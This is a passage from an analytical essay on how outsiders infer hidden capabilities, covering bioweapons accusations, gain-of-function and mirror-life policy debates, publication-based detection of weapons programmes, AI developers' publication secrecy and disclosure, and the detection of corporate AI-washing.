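Together, the three projects covered production, delivery and an altered pathogen. Under Carnegie's cohesion test, an assessor would have asked whether one office was coordinating them. Washington would very likely have protested if a country it distrusted had run the same combination of projects. Leitenberg says nobody has ever explained on what basis American officials could call another state's programme offensive when they allowed their own agencies to do offensive research, develop single munitions, run some tests and produce small quantities of agents.

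In May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but he published no evidence. Carl Ford, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, had made the same charge in March. Ford explained that he said "effort" instead of "program" because a programme would suggest something much more substantial than the government had seen. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said only that Cuba had the capacity and capability to do such research. Leitenberg objects that this would be true of every country in Europe. By 2004 Bolton conceded that the intelligence was "problematic", though he still called Cuba a threat.

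If nearly every country with a modern medical industry has a capability, the likelihood ratio for that capability is close to 1. Cuba had such an industry, and its own documents listed eleven relevant institutes. Fidel Castro said their doors were open. An American research group toured nine facilities that October, but only five of them were on Cuba's lists, and the visitors had agreed beforehand that the tour was not an inspection. The tour therefore did little to support either Bolton's accusation or Castro's denial.

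### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of it. It lied about the programme rather than relying on a careful definition of defence.

A 1979 outbreak of disease in the city of Sverdlovsk was the sign that outsiders noticed most. It followed an accidental release from a military facility and, according to Rosenberg, killed roughly a hundred civilians. American officials suspected a weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

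The outbreak was strong evidence that the facility was handling something dangerous, but weaker evidence of why, because a vaccine laboratory can have an accident too. Secrecy about everything else at the site also made the meat explanation harder to believe. Outsiders learned the programme's purpose from Soviet scientists who defected, as the CIA had learned the purpose of Taiwan's programme from Chang Hsien-yi.

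In 1993, Russia's foreign intelligence service published a list of signs that a country has a biological weapons programme. The signs included special training for troops, secret research at medical sites, vaccine stocks beyond peacetime needs and outbreaks of diseases foreign to the region. Leitenberg points out that the list would always have fitted the Soviet programme, and he calls it "superindicative" because it describes the maximum of everything in a large and ambitious national effort. An analyst who relied on it would probably detect another programme on the Soviet scale but could easily miss a small one.

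American military intelligence drew up a different kind of list in the same year, comparing weapons facilities with legitimate ones on forty characteristics, including funding, staff, security and safety. Leitenberg thinks the list distinguished weapons sites from commercial ones reasonably well. It would probably have been less useful for distinguishing them from secret biodefence laboratories, which might have similar security and funding.

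### The quarrel over "gain-of-function" research

Whether a denial is true can also depend on how a term is defined. In May 2021 Anthony Fauci, who headed the infectious disease institute at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a Senate committee that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Senator Rand Paul disputed this then and again in July. They disagreed about whether virus research at the Wuhan institute was gain-of-function, but neither man denied that American money had supported it.

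Taken literally, "gain of function" covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Paul argued that the Wuhan experiments fitted a general definition that the NIH itself had used. Fauci relied on a narrower definition from the government's oversight rules, which concerned pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people. He said that qualified staff had judged the work to fall outside it. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then the NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that whether the agency had funded such research depended on the definition, and that in the generic sense it had.

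Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the government's biosecurity advisory board, argued for precision about gain-of-function research at a 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). He said that biologists widely use gain-of-function methods for harmless purposes, and that organisms also gain functions in nature. The 2011 debate concerned a particular line of influenza research in two laboratories. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people stopped distinguishing such experiments from ordinary ones, and the argument became political. If that is right, an unqualified "yes" from Fauci would have misled many people into imagining the most dangerous kind of experiment.

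Paul's side can reply that an unqualified "no" was also misleading. Most people who heard it had never read the oversight rules and would have concluded that the NIH had funded no such research. The agency also had an interest in the answer, and its own staff had decided whether the rules covered the experiments. Their decision may have been right, but outsiders had reason to want someone else to check it.

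Under Fauci's definition of gain-of-function research, his denial would have been true if the NIH had funded no virus experiments in Wuhan, or even if it had funded many that fell outside the oversight rules. His denial was therefore weak evidence about what the scientists had done. The senators would have learned more from a description of the experiments than from a yes or no. The definition has no bearing on how the pandemic began, and Imperiale said there was no credible evidence that anyone had genetically modified the virus.

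Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* describes a May 2025 White House order that told federal agencies to govern, limit and track "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The word "dangerous" excludes harmless work, but regulators still have to decide which experiments it covers.

### Mirror bacteria and the warning of December 2024

Imperiale raised this history because he saw the same confusion beginning over mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things rely almost entirely on one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Chemists do make individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) treats these molecules as outside the main concern, though possibly not free of risk.

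Until recently, many biologists thought making a mirror cell would be a fine achievement. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, synthetic biologist John Glass recalls that none of the 80 or 90 specialists at a 2018 US National Science Foundation workshop thought making one was a bad idea, and several groups received funding to start. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

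In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the natural predators that keep other bacteria in check. They said that nobody should create such organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their recommendation that institutions should not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders should make clear they will not support it.

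Some of the signatories of this declaration of restraint worked in the field it would restrict. They gave up a possible source of money and prestige, so by Spence's condition their declaration is more informative than a similar one from people who could never have done the work. They still gave up fairly little, because mirror bacteria were probably decades away and the signatories wanted work on mirror molecules to continue.

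The declaration seems to have influenced what laboratories were doing, or at least to have matched it. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be working on a mirror organism. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND Corporation study, that some laboratories had stated the goal of constructing a viable mirror cell. WHO says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. These accounts may all refer to the same projects, which some writers regard as finished and others as just beginning.

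Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion was weak and that some existing antibiotics should work. He expects mirror bacteria to pose a much smaller risk than drug-resistant pathogens. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of workshop participants in which 31 per cent opposed prohibition and 27 per cent supported it, though 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

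### Where to stop before the last step

People who agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria still disagree about the research that leads towards them. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) criticised the *Science* warning for giving little guidance on which earlier work was acceptable. All five, two synthetic biologists, a sociologist, a philosopher and a bioethicist, support a ban on mirror bacteria. But scientists could read the warning as allowing any precursor research up to the point where making a mirror bacterium becomes "almost trivial". Everyone could then observe the ban while completing nearly all the components, and the ban would protect people only as long as nobody took the easy last step.

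They could also read it as forbidding anything that might some day help. Evans and colleagues consider that absurd, because "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge". A rule against every component would stop useful medicine to prevent a danger that may never arise.

They propose barriers at intermediate points, where scientists and the public would pause and decide whether to go on. A good barrier must make it obvious whether someone has crossed it, and must also carry some moral or cultural weight. Their model is the line in human gene editing between changes to a living person and changes that descendants inherit, which has held for about fifty years. They contrast it with allowing edits only for "serious" disease, a word that people can stretch a little at a time, much as the meaning of "protection research" had stretched in Sweden.

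The mirror ribosome has attracted the most attention of the five candidate barriers that Evans and colleagues discuss. Ribosomes make proteins in every living cell, and nobody has built a mirror one. Evans and colleagues think it would be clear if a scientist had done so, and that building one could be the prohibited step for now. They reject barriers close to the end, such as allowing scientists to make a mirror bacterium but not to release it, because little would then prevent a reckless or careless person from taking the remaining steps.

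The two-day workshop at the US National Academies in September 2025 took up the same question. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up by signatories of the warning, had requested it. James Smith of the fund asked for unambiguous technical milestones to serve as stopping points. Andrew Ellington, another participant, thought the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Others were less sure how much it mattered, since significant technical hurdles might still separate a mirror ribosome from a living organism. One panellist said it was too early to settle on ways to reduce the risk. The speakers gave their own views, and the workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

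Alta Charo, a legal scholar who had helped to lead the National Academies' study of human gene editing, warned the participants about drafting, because laws against human cloning in the 1990s often defined cloning so badly that they also banned laboratory work nobody had meant to stop. She also argued that a moratorium with no stated conditions for ending it is a disguised prohibition. The organisers of a 2015 summit on gene editing had called for a pause until there was a "societal consensus", without defining the term.

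A definition of mirror life can also be too narrow. Workshop participants took the term to mean a self-replicating organism made entirely from reversed molecules. If a law used that definition, a scientist who made such an organism with a few ordinary molecules could truthfully say it was not mirror life. The resulting dispute would resemble the one over gain-of-function research, but the organism could be much more dangerous.

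Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou studies mirror molecules, objects to drawing the line so early. His group has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from success. Even if it succeeded, he says, the ribosome could make only short proteins, and a living mirror cell would be vastly more complicated. He thinks restrictions on basic research would be premature, and that the same reasoning would justify restrictions in chemistry, physics and computer science. They would also delay work on a mirror ribosome, which could speed up the search for drugs.

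Zhu accepts some limits. He and other scientists have voluntarily committed not to create dangerous organisms, mirror or ordinary. He also suggests a different checkpoint, the first ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would still have time to act after that.

The disagreement is largely about how long the last steps would take. If they took decades, Zhu's checkpoint would protect useful research at little risk. But progress on ordinary cells could shorten the later steps, and a government that waited for the checkpoint would have to write and enforce rules while laboratories were moving ahead. Zhu's estimate deserves weight because he knows from experience how slow the work is, but he also runs a laboratory that an early line would restrict. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning, has a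 commercial interest because he co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins. He told BBC Science Focus that a line should preserve most beneficial work but never sit just before the final bad outcome, which is a sensible position even though it would suit his company.

### The statements of 2026

In 2026, official bodies moved towards early limits but did not agree where to set them. WHO wrote in February that mirror life was probably at least a decade away, that some scientists regarded the mirror ribosome as a red line, and that discussions continued about which enabling technologies to avoid, if any. In March, the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. It also concluded, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, that laboratories had already built several foundational parts and that further progress could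 enable a wider range of people to attempt the rest.

In 2025 a UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, later proposed starting with a global moratorium on research explicitly intended to advance towards them. Hardly anyone admits to that intention, so his version should be easy to accept but would restrain very little. A laboratory that built a mirror ribosome to make drugs, for example, would comply with it. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but said he could accept it if people never took the next step of putting it into a cell. Other proposals, such as legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell, would depend less on intentions.

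Kalra and colleagues are more pessimistic about waiting. In July they argued that there are few reliable early warning signs, so governments cannot count on adjusting their rules as the science develops, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If they are right, a false negative would do far more harm than a false positive. That is a reason to act on weak evidence, but the evidence is still weak, because a laboratory making mirror molecules is very probably looking for drugs.

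They also recommend that the United States clearly commit not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and they call secrecy infeasible and destabilising. On its own, such a commitment would give other states little reason to believe it, and the record of 2001 shows how it could fail. A government that feared a rival's mirror organism would have a defensive reason to study one, and its lawyers might conclude that the study was legal. The *Science* paper anticipated part of this problem. It supported research into the risks and countermeasures only if scientists did it transparently and did not move closer to making the organism.

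RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published on 17 November 2026, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to thirty years. That range is consistent with both Zhu's position and his critics'. Governments could probably wait safely for his checkpoint if development takes close to thirty years, but if it takes closer to ten, laboratories would reach any stopping point based on an early component well before 2036, and nobody has yet agreed on one.

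## What scientific publications reveal

A rule that stops research at an early component works only if somebody notices when a laboratory reaches it, and outsiders usually look first at what scientists publish. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause, according to the Nuclear Museum. Two years later, as an army lieutenant, Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He inferred that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the Allied bomb, recounted this in The New York Review of Books and judged the inference correct.

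According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, new issues of foreign journals still reached Flerov, and only the nuclear articles were missing. An innocent explanation was that American physicists had left nuclear research for other war work, as most Soviet physicists had in 1941. But then papers on other branches of physics should have become rarer too.

Ptak, a dealer in old science books, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of any American response to Flerov's 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. This silence was easier to explain because, as Ptak points out, Stalin's pact with Hitler had given Americans a good reason not to reply.

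Flerov could not tell from the journals how large the project was, how far it had got or whether it would succeed. Soviet spies were better placed to find out. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, date the spies' first reports of the British and American efforts to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, well before Flerov's letter. In October 1944, Merkulov told the interior minister, Lavrenty Beria, that the spies were still seeking details (*Letter from Boris Merkulov*, 1944). Peierls thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself. The army released Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

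People also remember the story because Flerov was right. Few historians would have written about a physicist who wrongly inferred a secret project from a gap in the journals, so the case doesn't show how often such inferences are correct.

### Counting papers and mapping authors

Analysts now use databases to do what Flerov did by eye. This statistical study of publications is called *bibliometrics*. An analyst chooses keywords for a subject, collects the papers that contain them and counts the papers published each year. The analyst can then draw a network of the scientists and institutions that have published together. A sudden rise in papers may mean that somebody has begun to fund the subject, while a sudden fall may mean that the work has ended or become secret. New links between previously separate groups may mean that somebody is combining their skills.

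At a 2015 conference, IAEA analyst Regine Schuler described how the agency extracts authors, titles and affiliations from technical papers and uses software to find clusters of links (Tabirian, 2015, *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*). Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment*, proposed comparing countries' nuclear capabilities in a similar way.

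The choice of keywords can determine what a publication search finds. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes a search that used technical terms because AI has no agreed definition and is part of many other technologies. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023), which tries to forecast scientific expertise, used 531,000 papers from 2015 to 2021 for its nuclear part. Its nuclear keywords include "plutonium" and "enriched uranium", but also "civil engineer" and "international community", which on their own would return papers about bridges and diplomacy.

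Keyword counts can also change with fashion, even when the research stays the same. When the label "AI" attracts grants, scientists have a reason to attach it to work they were already doing, and the count rises. After the controversy over gain-of-function research, a virologist might well avoid that term when describing the same experiment.

Raw counts also mislead because a country's whole output may be growing. If a country doubles its papers in every field, twice as many nuclear papers mean little. For this reason, *The Securitization of Science* (2026), a study of China's scientific collaboration, relies mainly on shares and on comparisons between fields.

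### Studies of North Korean science

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California collected papers that North Korean scientists wrote with foreign colleagues between 1958 and April 2018. The MacArthur Foundation's *Scientific collaboration may help North Korea evade sanctions* gives the total as 1,304, and KERA News reported that 913 had Chinese co-authors. Pollack and LaFoy's initial evaluation in *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (2018) found at least 100, or about 8 per cent, with identifiable importance for dual-use technology, weapons of mass destruction or other military purposes. The subjects included uranium purification, heavy vehicles, satellite images and cybersecurity.

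A paper was "of concern" if it needed a closer look. Michigan Public's *Open scientific collaboration may be helping North Korea cheat nuclear sanctions* (2018) also mentions joint research with plainly peaceful aims, such as a study of the volcano Mount Paektu with Western geologists. The list of papers of concern helps officials decide which collaborations might breach United Nations sanctions. It is weaker evidence of a weapons programme, since engineers in many countries publish on machine tools and satellite navigation. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst would need to know what share of papers from a similar country without such a programme would raise the same concern.

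One entry does look like an early warning. North Korean and Romanian scientists worked together on uranium purification in 1991 and 1992, when North Korea belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was about fourteen years from its first nuclear test. An analyst who gave that research more weight than the country's treaty membership would eventually have been right. But reactor fuel also requires purified uranium, and nothing in the papers indicated when a test might come.

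Joint papers are only a small part of North Korean science. King's College London's *North Korean scientists chemical and biological weapons programmes* draws on more than 29,000 papers published inside the country and identifies 33 of them as potentially interesting. It also cites a count of 318 North Korean articles in Web of Science, a large international database, so an analyst who searched only there would miss nearly all of the country's papers. North Korea tends not to name nuclear and missile scientists when it announces awards. If its journals leave out the same people, a map of the network based on publications will omit its most important members.

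Justin Hastings, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, used North Korean journals to study how the network changed from the start of the weapons programme to 2018. RSIS's *Seminar on Adopting a Network Analysis in Nuclear Proliferation Research* (2022) summarises his findings. Nuclear researchers collaborated more closely over time, and different areas of nuclear research became better connected, particularly before the programme's milestones. An assessor using the cohesion test in Carnegie's firewall would expect this pattern.

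But Hastings already knew when the milestones had occurred, and his data came from a country that built the bomb. Research communities may also grow closer in countries that never build one, simply because more people enter the field and meet. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* raises the possibility that public data and machine learning may one day make it impossible for a proliferator to evade detection. To support this, researchers would have to make predictions before the outcome was known and include countries that stopped their weapons programs, like Sweden.

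### What AI developers publish and withhold

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that papers need several approvals. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. That paper, published in 2017, set out the design behind today's large language models.

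The laboratory also had its reputation to consider. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' complaints that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, and his team counted the papers and preprints published by all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They included only work whose first or corresponding author was employed by the company. More than half of the companies had none, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The others had 2,077 between them. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40 per cent of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had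 written five or more of the qualifying papers.

These figures leave out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review can take months or years. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas also thinks AI companies often gain little commercially by disclosing an advance, whereas drug companies can protect published findings with patents. Google, for example, patented parts of the Transformer but received no payment for them.

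*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models and with what effects.

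Some of the fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues made significant changes to the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The new indicators could easily explain the losses of two to six points at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but the losses of 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral are harder to explain that way. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a loss of information under any scoring rules.

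Google's score on the index barely changed between the edition before the reported limits on DeepMind's papers and the edition after them. A company can describe a finished model fairly fully while withholding the research for its next one, so the index is a poor guide to what a laboratory is working towards.

### Whether fewer papers mean a new direction

The likelihood ratio for DeepMind's embargo is probably close to 1, because a company would hide its best ideas whether it was pursuing superintelligence or only wanted a better chatbot than its rivals. Much of the research that a company would need for superintelligence also improves the products it sells. The silence that Flerov noticed in American journals in 1942 was stronger evidence, because nobody was selling nuclear products then and commercial secrecy was an unlikely reason for it.

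Google's later record does not settle whether the embargo was a sign of hidden progress. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, which could have seemed to confirm that it was. But by August 2026, Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described Google's models as uncompetitive with the most advanced American ones. Google did change direction. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reported in July 2026 that within a year the company had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors. AlphaFold is Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Financial Times learned of the reassignments from job moves and from people familiar with the matter.

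A company's general openness is no better a guide to its aims. IBM received the index's highest score ever, 95. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14, though Midjourney is best known for generating images and xAI builds general-purpose models.

A gap in one subject would be more informative. If a laboratory stopped publishing on AI systems that do AI research but continued to publish on everything else, outsiders would learn which subject it thought worth protecting, though the reason could still be competition.

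Failure to publish is also stronger evidence if the actor has promised to publish. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that in August 2025 sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments over a late safety report on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Without the earlier commitment, outsiders would have had no agreed date by which to call the report late.

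### Papers compared with declarations

Publications are most likely to reveal more than declarations about work towards a capability when the scientists doing it want credit. Some laboratories openly said they aimed to build a mirror cell, because in academic biology an ambitious goal can attract money and prestige. Scientists in a weapons programme or a company have less freedom to publish, and publishing may harm their employer.

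Even open publications appear late. *The Securitization of Science* describes co-authorship as an indirect trace of funders' decisions, visible only after a publication lag. A delay of a year or two may matter little for a nuclear programme that lasts decades, but it matters a great deal in AI. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November 2026, Mills used more than two dozen sources to report that staff at the two companies were worried about models the public had not seen. Outsiders learned of those worries because people talked to a journalist.

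Companies can also publish to influence how people see them. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released some of the company's internal measurements for the first time. They were measurements of *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (刘, 2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that models below 0.8 had begun to make breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki proposed perplexity as one basis for common safety standards. The article also mentions the suspicion that AI companies' warnings about their own models are a form of marketing. OpenAI chose which measurements to release, and its motive may have been safety, marketing or both.

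In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do AI research instead of people, to be the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They expect outsiders who infer it from indirect signals to be "far less reliable" than developers who monitor it internally. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because a paper seldom reveals how much of the work an AI system did.

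Better evidence inside a company helps the public only if somebody can report it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear may be genuine, but such control would give the companies a say over the evidence others use to check their declarations.

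## What spending and hiring reveal

An organisation can stop publishing more easily than it can stop buying equipment and hiring people, so analysts also track its spending and hiring. Throughout the Cold War, the CIA estimated Soviet defence spending by counting what it could observe, such as ships, aircraft and soldiers, and multiplying each number by an estimated price. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate in roubles, which raised defence's estimated share of Soviet output from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent.

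Most of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from higher price estimates, not from the discovery of new forces. The agency had overestimated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories and so underestimated the cost of weapons it had already counted. Other factors may have contributed, because the agency also doubled the share of the total that it attributed to weapons and construction, from about 20 to about 40 per cent. One critic at the time doubted that prices alone could explain such a large error.

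Dollar comparisons of military spending can also depend heavily on how personnel are valued. In *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76*, the CIA put the Soviet effort in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than American spending. Without personnel costs, the United States had spent about 10 per cent more than the Soviet Union over the whole period, although the Soviet Union was ahead by 1976. Personnel made such a difference because the CIA valued Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay. The CIA also considered its estimates for research and development much less reliable than the rest, which is a problem for anyone looking for a new capability, since it often appears first in research budgets.

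An organisation's total spending measures its effort, but it doesn't show what the money was for, and the results also depend on prices, skill and luck. Sweden's defence researchers wanted nearly as much money to protect the country against nuclear weapons as to develop them. Even an agreement to limit weapons may have little effect on a budget. In its *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1978), the CIA expected that SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation, would not by itself significantly slow the growth of Soviet defence spending.

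Prices also make AI companies' accounts harder to interpret. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. The company mainly blamed a $2 billion charge for matching donations and $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in its *Leading AI companies* dataset. About half of that spending may therefore have been at the higher price, and an outsider who assumed a constant price would have overestimated how much computing the company had gained.

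Counting chips can also understate growth in computing power, because chips improve. Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google grew by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the total computing power shipped doubled.

### Staff, job advertisements and patents

A company's accounts seldom show how much it spends on AI, so economists look for other traces. Lou and Wu (2021), who studied drug companies, and Babina and colleagues (2024), who covered a wider range of American firms, helped establish the use of employment data. Babina and colleagues identified skills that tend to appear in job advertisements alongside terms like "machine learning", then used career records to estimate what share of each firm's staff had them. Unlike advertisements, which show only whom a firm would like to hire, career records show whom it employs. Patents can show what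 a firm has invented, although many firms keep useful inventions secret.

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, measured the AI capability of Chinese listed firms between 2016 and 2022 from the firms' statements about their AI strategy, the staff they recruited and the AI assets they had built up. They measured each technical field's readiness for AI by counting how often its classification codes appeared on the same patent as those for AI. AI capability brought larger gains in productivity and innovation in fields that were ready for it, and these gains came mainly from progress outside the firm. Two firms with the same number of AI engineers can therefore get different results if one works in a field that is readier for AI. The capability measure cannot be used to check firms' statements independently, because it is partly based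 on them.

Other researchers have compared such measures with outside data. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used the annual reports that large American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports. The researchers had a language model read the passages about AI and rate each company from 1 (no current use of AI) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). The average ratings by industry had a correlation of 0.76 with a Census Bureau survey of AI use, where 1 would be a perfect match. For 2025, the correlation with purchases of AI services recorded by the payments company Ramp was 0.87.

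These correlations suggest that declarations can be informative when a false one brings a legal penalty, as Spence's condition predicts. But they only show that the ratings rank industries in roughly the right order, not whether the ratings can separate an honest bank from one that exaggerates. Also, most of the businesses in both comparison samples are outside the S&P 500.

### Detecting firms that claim too much

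Investors reward companies for sounding advanced, so some claim to have more AI than they do, a practice known as *AI-washing*. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) built a system to detect it. They collected annual reports, images and videos of earnings calls from 4,892 companies listed in mainland China. The data cover 88,412 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from 2019 to mid-2025.

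The system extracts specific claims about AI from a company's text and looks for images and video that support or contradict them. It then compares the claims with 68 measurements from outside the company's publicity. These cover AI patents and how often later patents cite them, the number of AI job advertisements and the skills required, research spending, and computing equipment listed in procurement records.

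One manufacturer said it had fully deployed AI inspection on all 12 of its production lines, but its own demonstration video showed a person checking the parts by hand. The company had filed no AI patents in two years and advertised no AI jobs, and its research spending was low for its industry. The system gave it a risk score of 87 out of 100. A software company that made similar claims scored 12 because it had filed 14 AI patent applications in a year and greatly increased its advertising for AI staff.

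In data from 2024 and 2025, 89 per cent of the firm-quarters that the system flagged were labelled as AI-washing, and it flagged 87 per cent of all firm-quarters with that label. Without the outside measurements, the figures were 83 and 81 per cent. Patents added 2.3 points to a combined accuracy score, job advertisements a further 1.7, and research spending and computing another 1.0. These gains depend on the order in which the signals were added, since each gain includes only what the earlier signals missed.

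The labels are the main weakness. Wen and Guo first selected companies that ranked in the top quarter of their industry for talking about AI and the bottom quarter for investing in it. Six experts then reviewed a sample. The outside measurements resemble the investment data used in this selection, so the system may partly have rediscovered the selection rule. Some of their headline figures also need care. They give the system's lead over the best text-only method as 17.4 points, but their reported scores imply more than 21.

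Chinese regulators had confirmed violations in 1,247 firm-quarters, which provided a more independent check. The system found 89 per cent of these. Its reported precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 81 per cent, but this figure depends on which other companies the test included, because a set made up only of violators could produce no false alarms.

Here too, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common AI-washing is. Wen and Guo labelled 12.4 per cent of firm-quarters as AI-washing. If that share held in the test period, the system wrongly flagged about 1.5 per cent of honest firm-quarters. Regulators had confirmed violations in only 1.4 per cent of the whole dataset. If that were the true rate of AI-washing, and the system's error rates stayed the same, slightly less than half of its alarms would be correct.

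Wen and Guo examined 400 of the system's mistakes. The most common false alarms were young companies that were sincerely ambitious but had little to show yet. Many of the missed cases were companies that had prepared diagrams and videos to match their false claims. Procurement records are less complete for small firms, so the system may also judge them less accurately. In a very small trial with 14 regulatory analysts, those given the system's evidence reports found more of the true cases and finished 43 per cent faster. Wen and Guo recommend using the scores only to decide which cases experts should review.

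### Why the opposite gap is harder to find

An actor that builds a capability's components while renouncing the capability often claims less than it has. In principle, an analyst might detect this by looking for modest claims alongside heavy hiring, many patents and large purchases of computing. Large projects are also hard to hide completely, particularly if a company wants to sell shares and must publish its accounts.

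But hiding evidence is usually easier than fabricating it. A company that exaggerates has to hire engineers or invent something if it wants the outside record to support its claims. A company that understates its work can recruit through personal contacts, keep its inventions secret and rent computers through another firm. It will lose some applicants and some patent protection, but it may accept those losses. An analyst would then see few claims and few traces, just as with a company that has no AI programme, and both companies would get a 1 on Yu and colleagues' scale.

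The manufacturer had made a precise claim about 12 production lines, which a video could contradict. A list of a company's engineers cannot as directly contradict its denial that it is building superintelligence, because their skills have other uses too. Unusually high spending is therefore weaker evidence against a denial than unusually low spending is against a boast.

The accuracy of such a method would also be difficult to measure. Wen and Guo could compare their results with official findings that companies had exaggerated. But regulators have had little reason to compile a similar list of companies that hid their capabilities, since investors seldom complain that a company understated what it could do.

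### What AI developers spend on research

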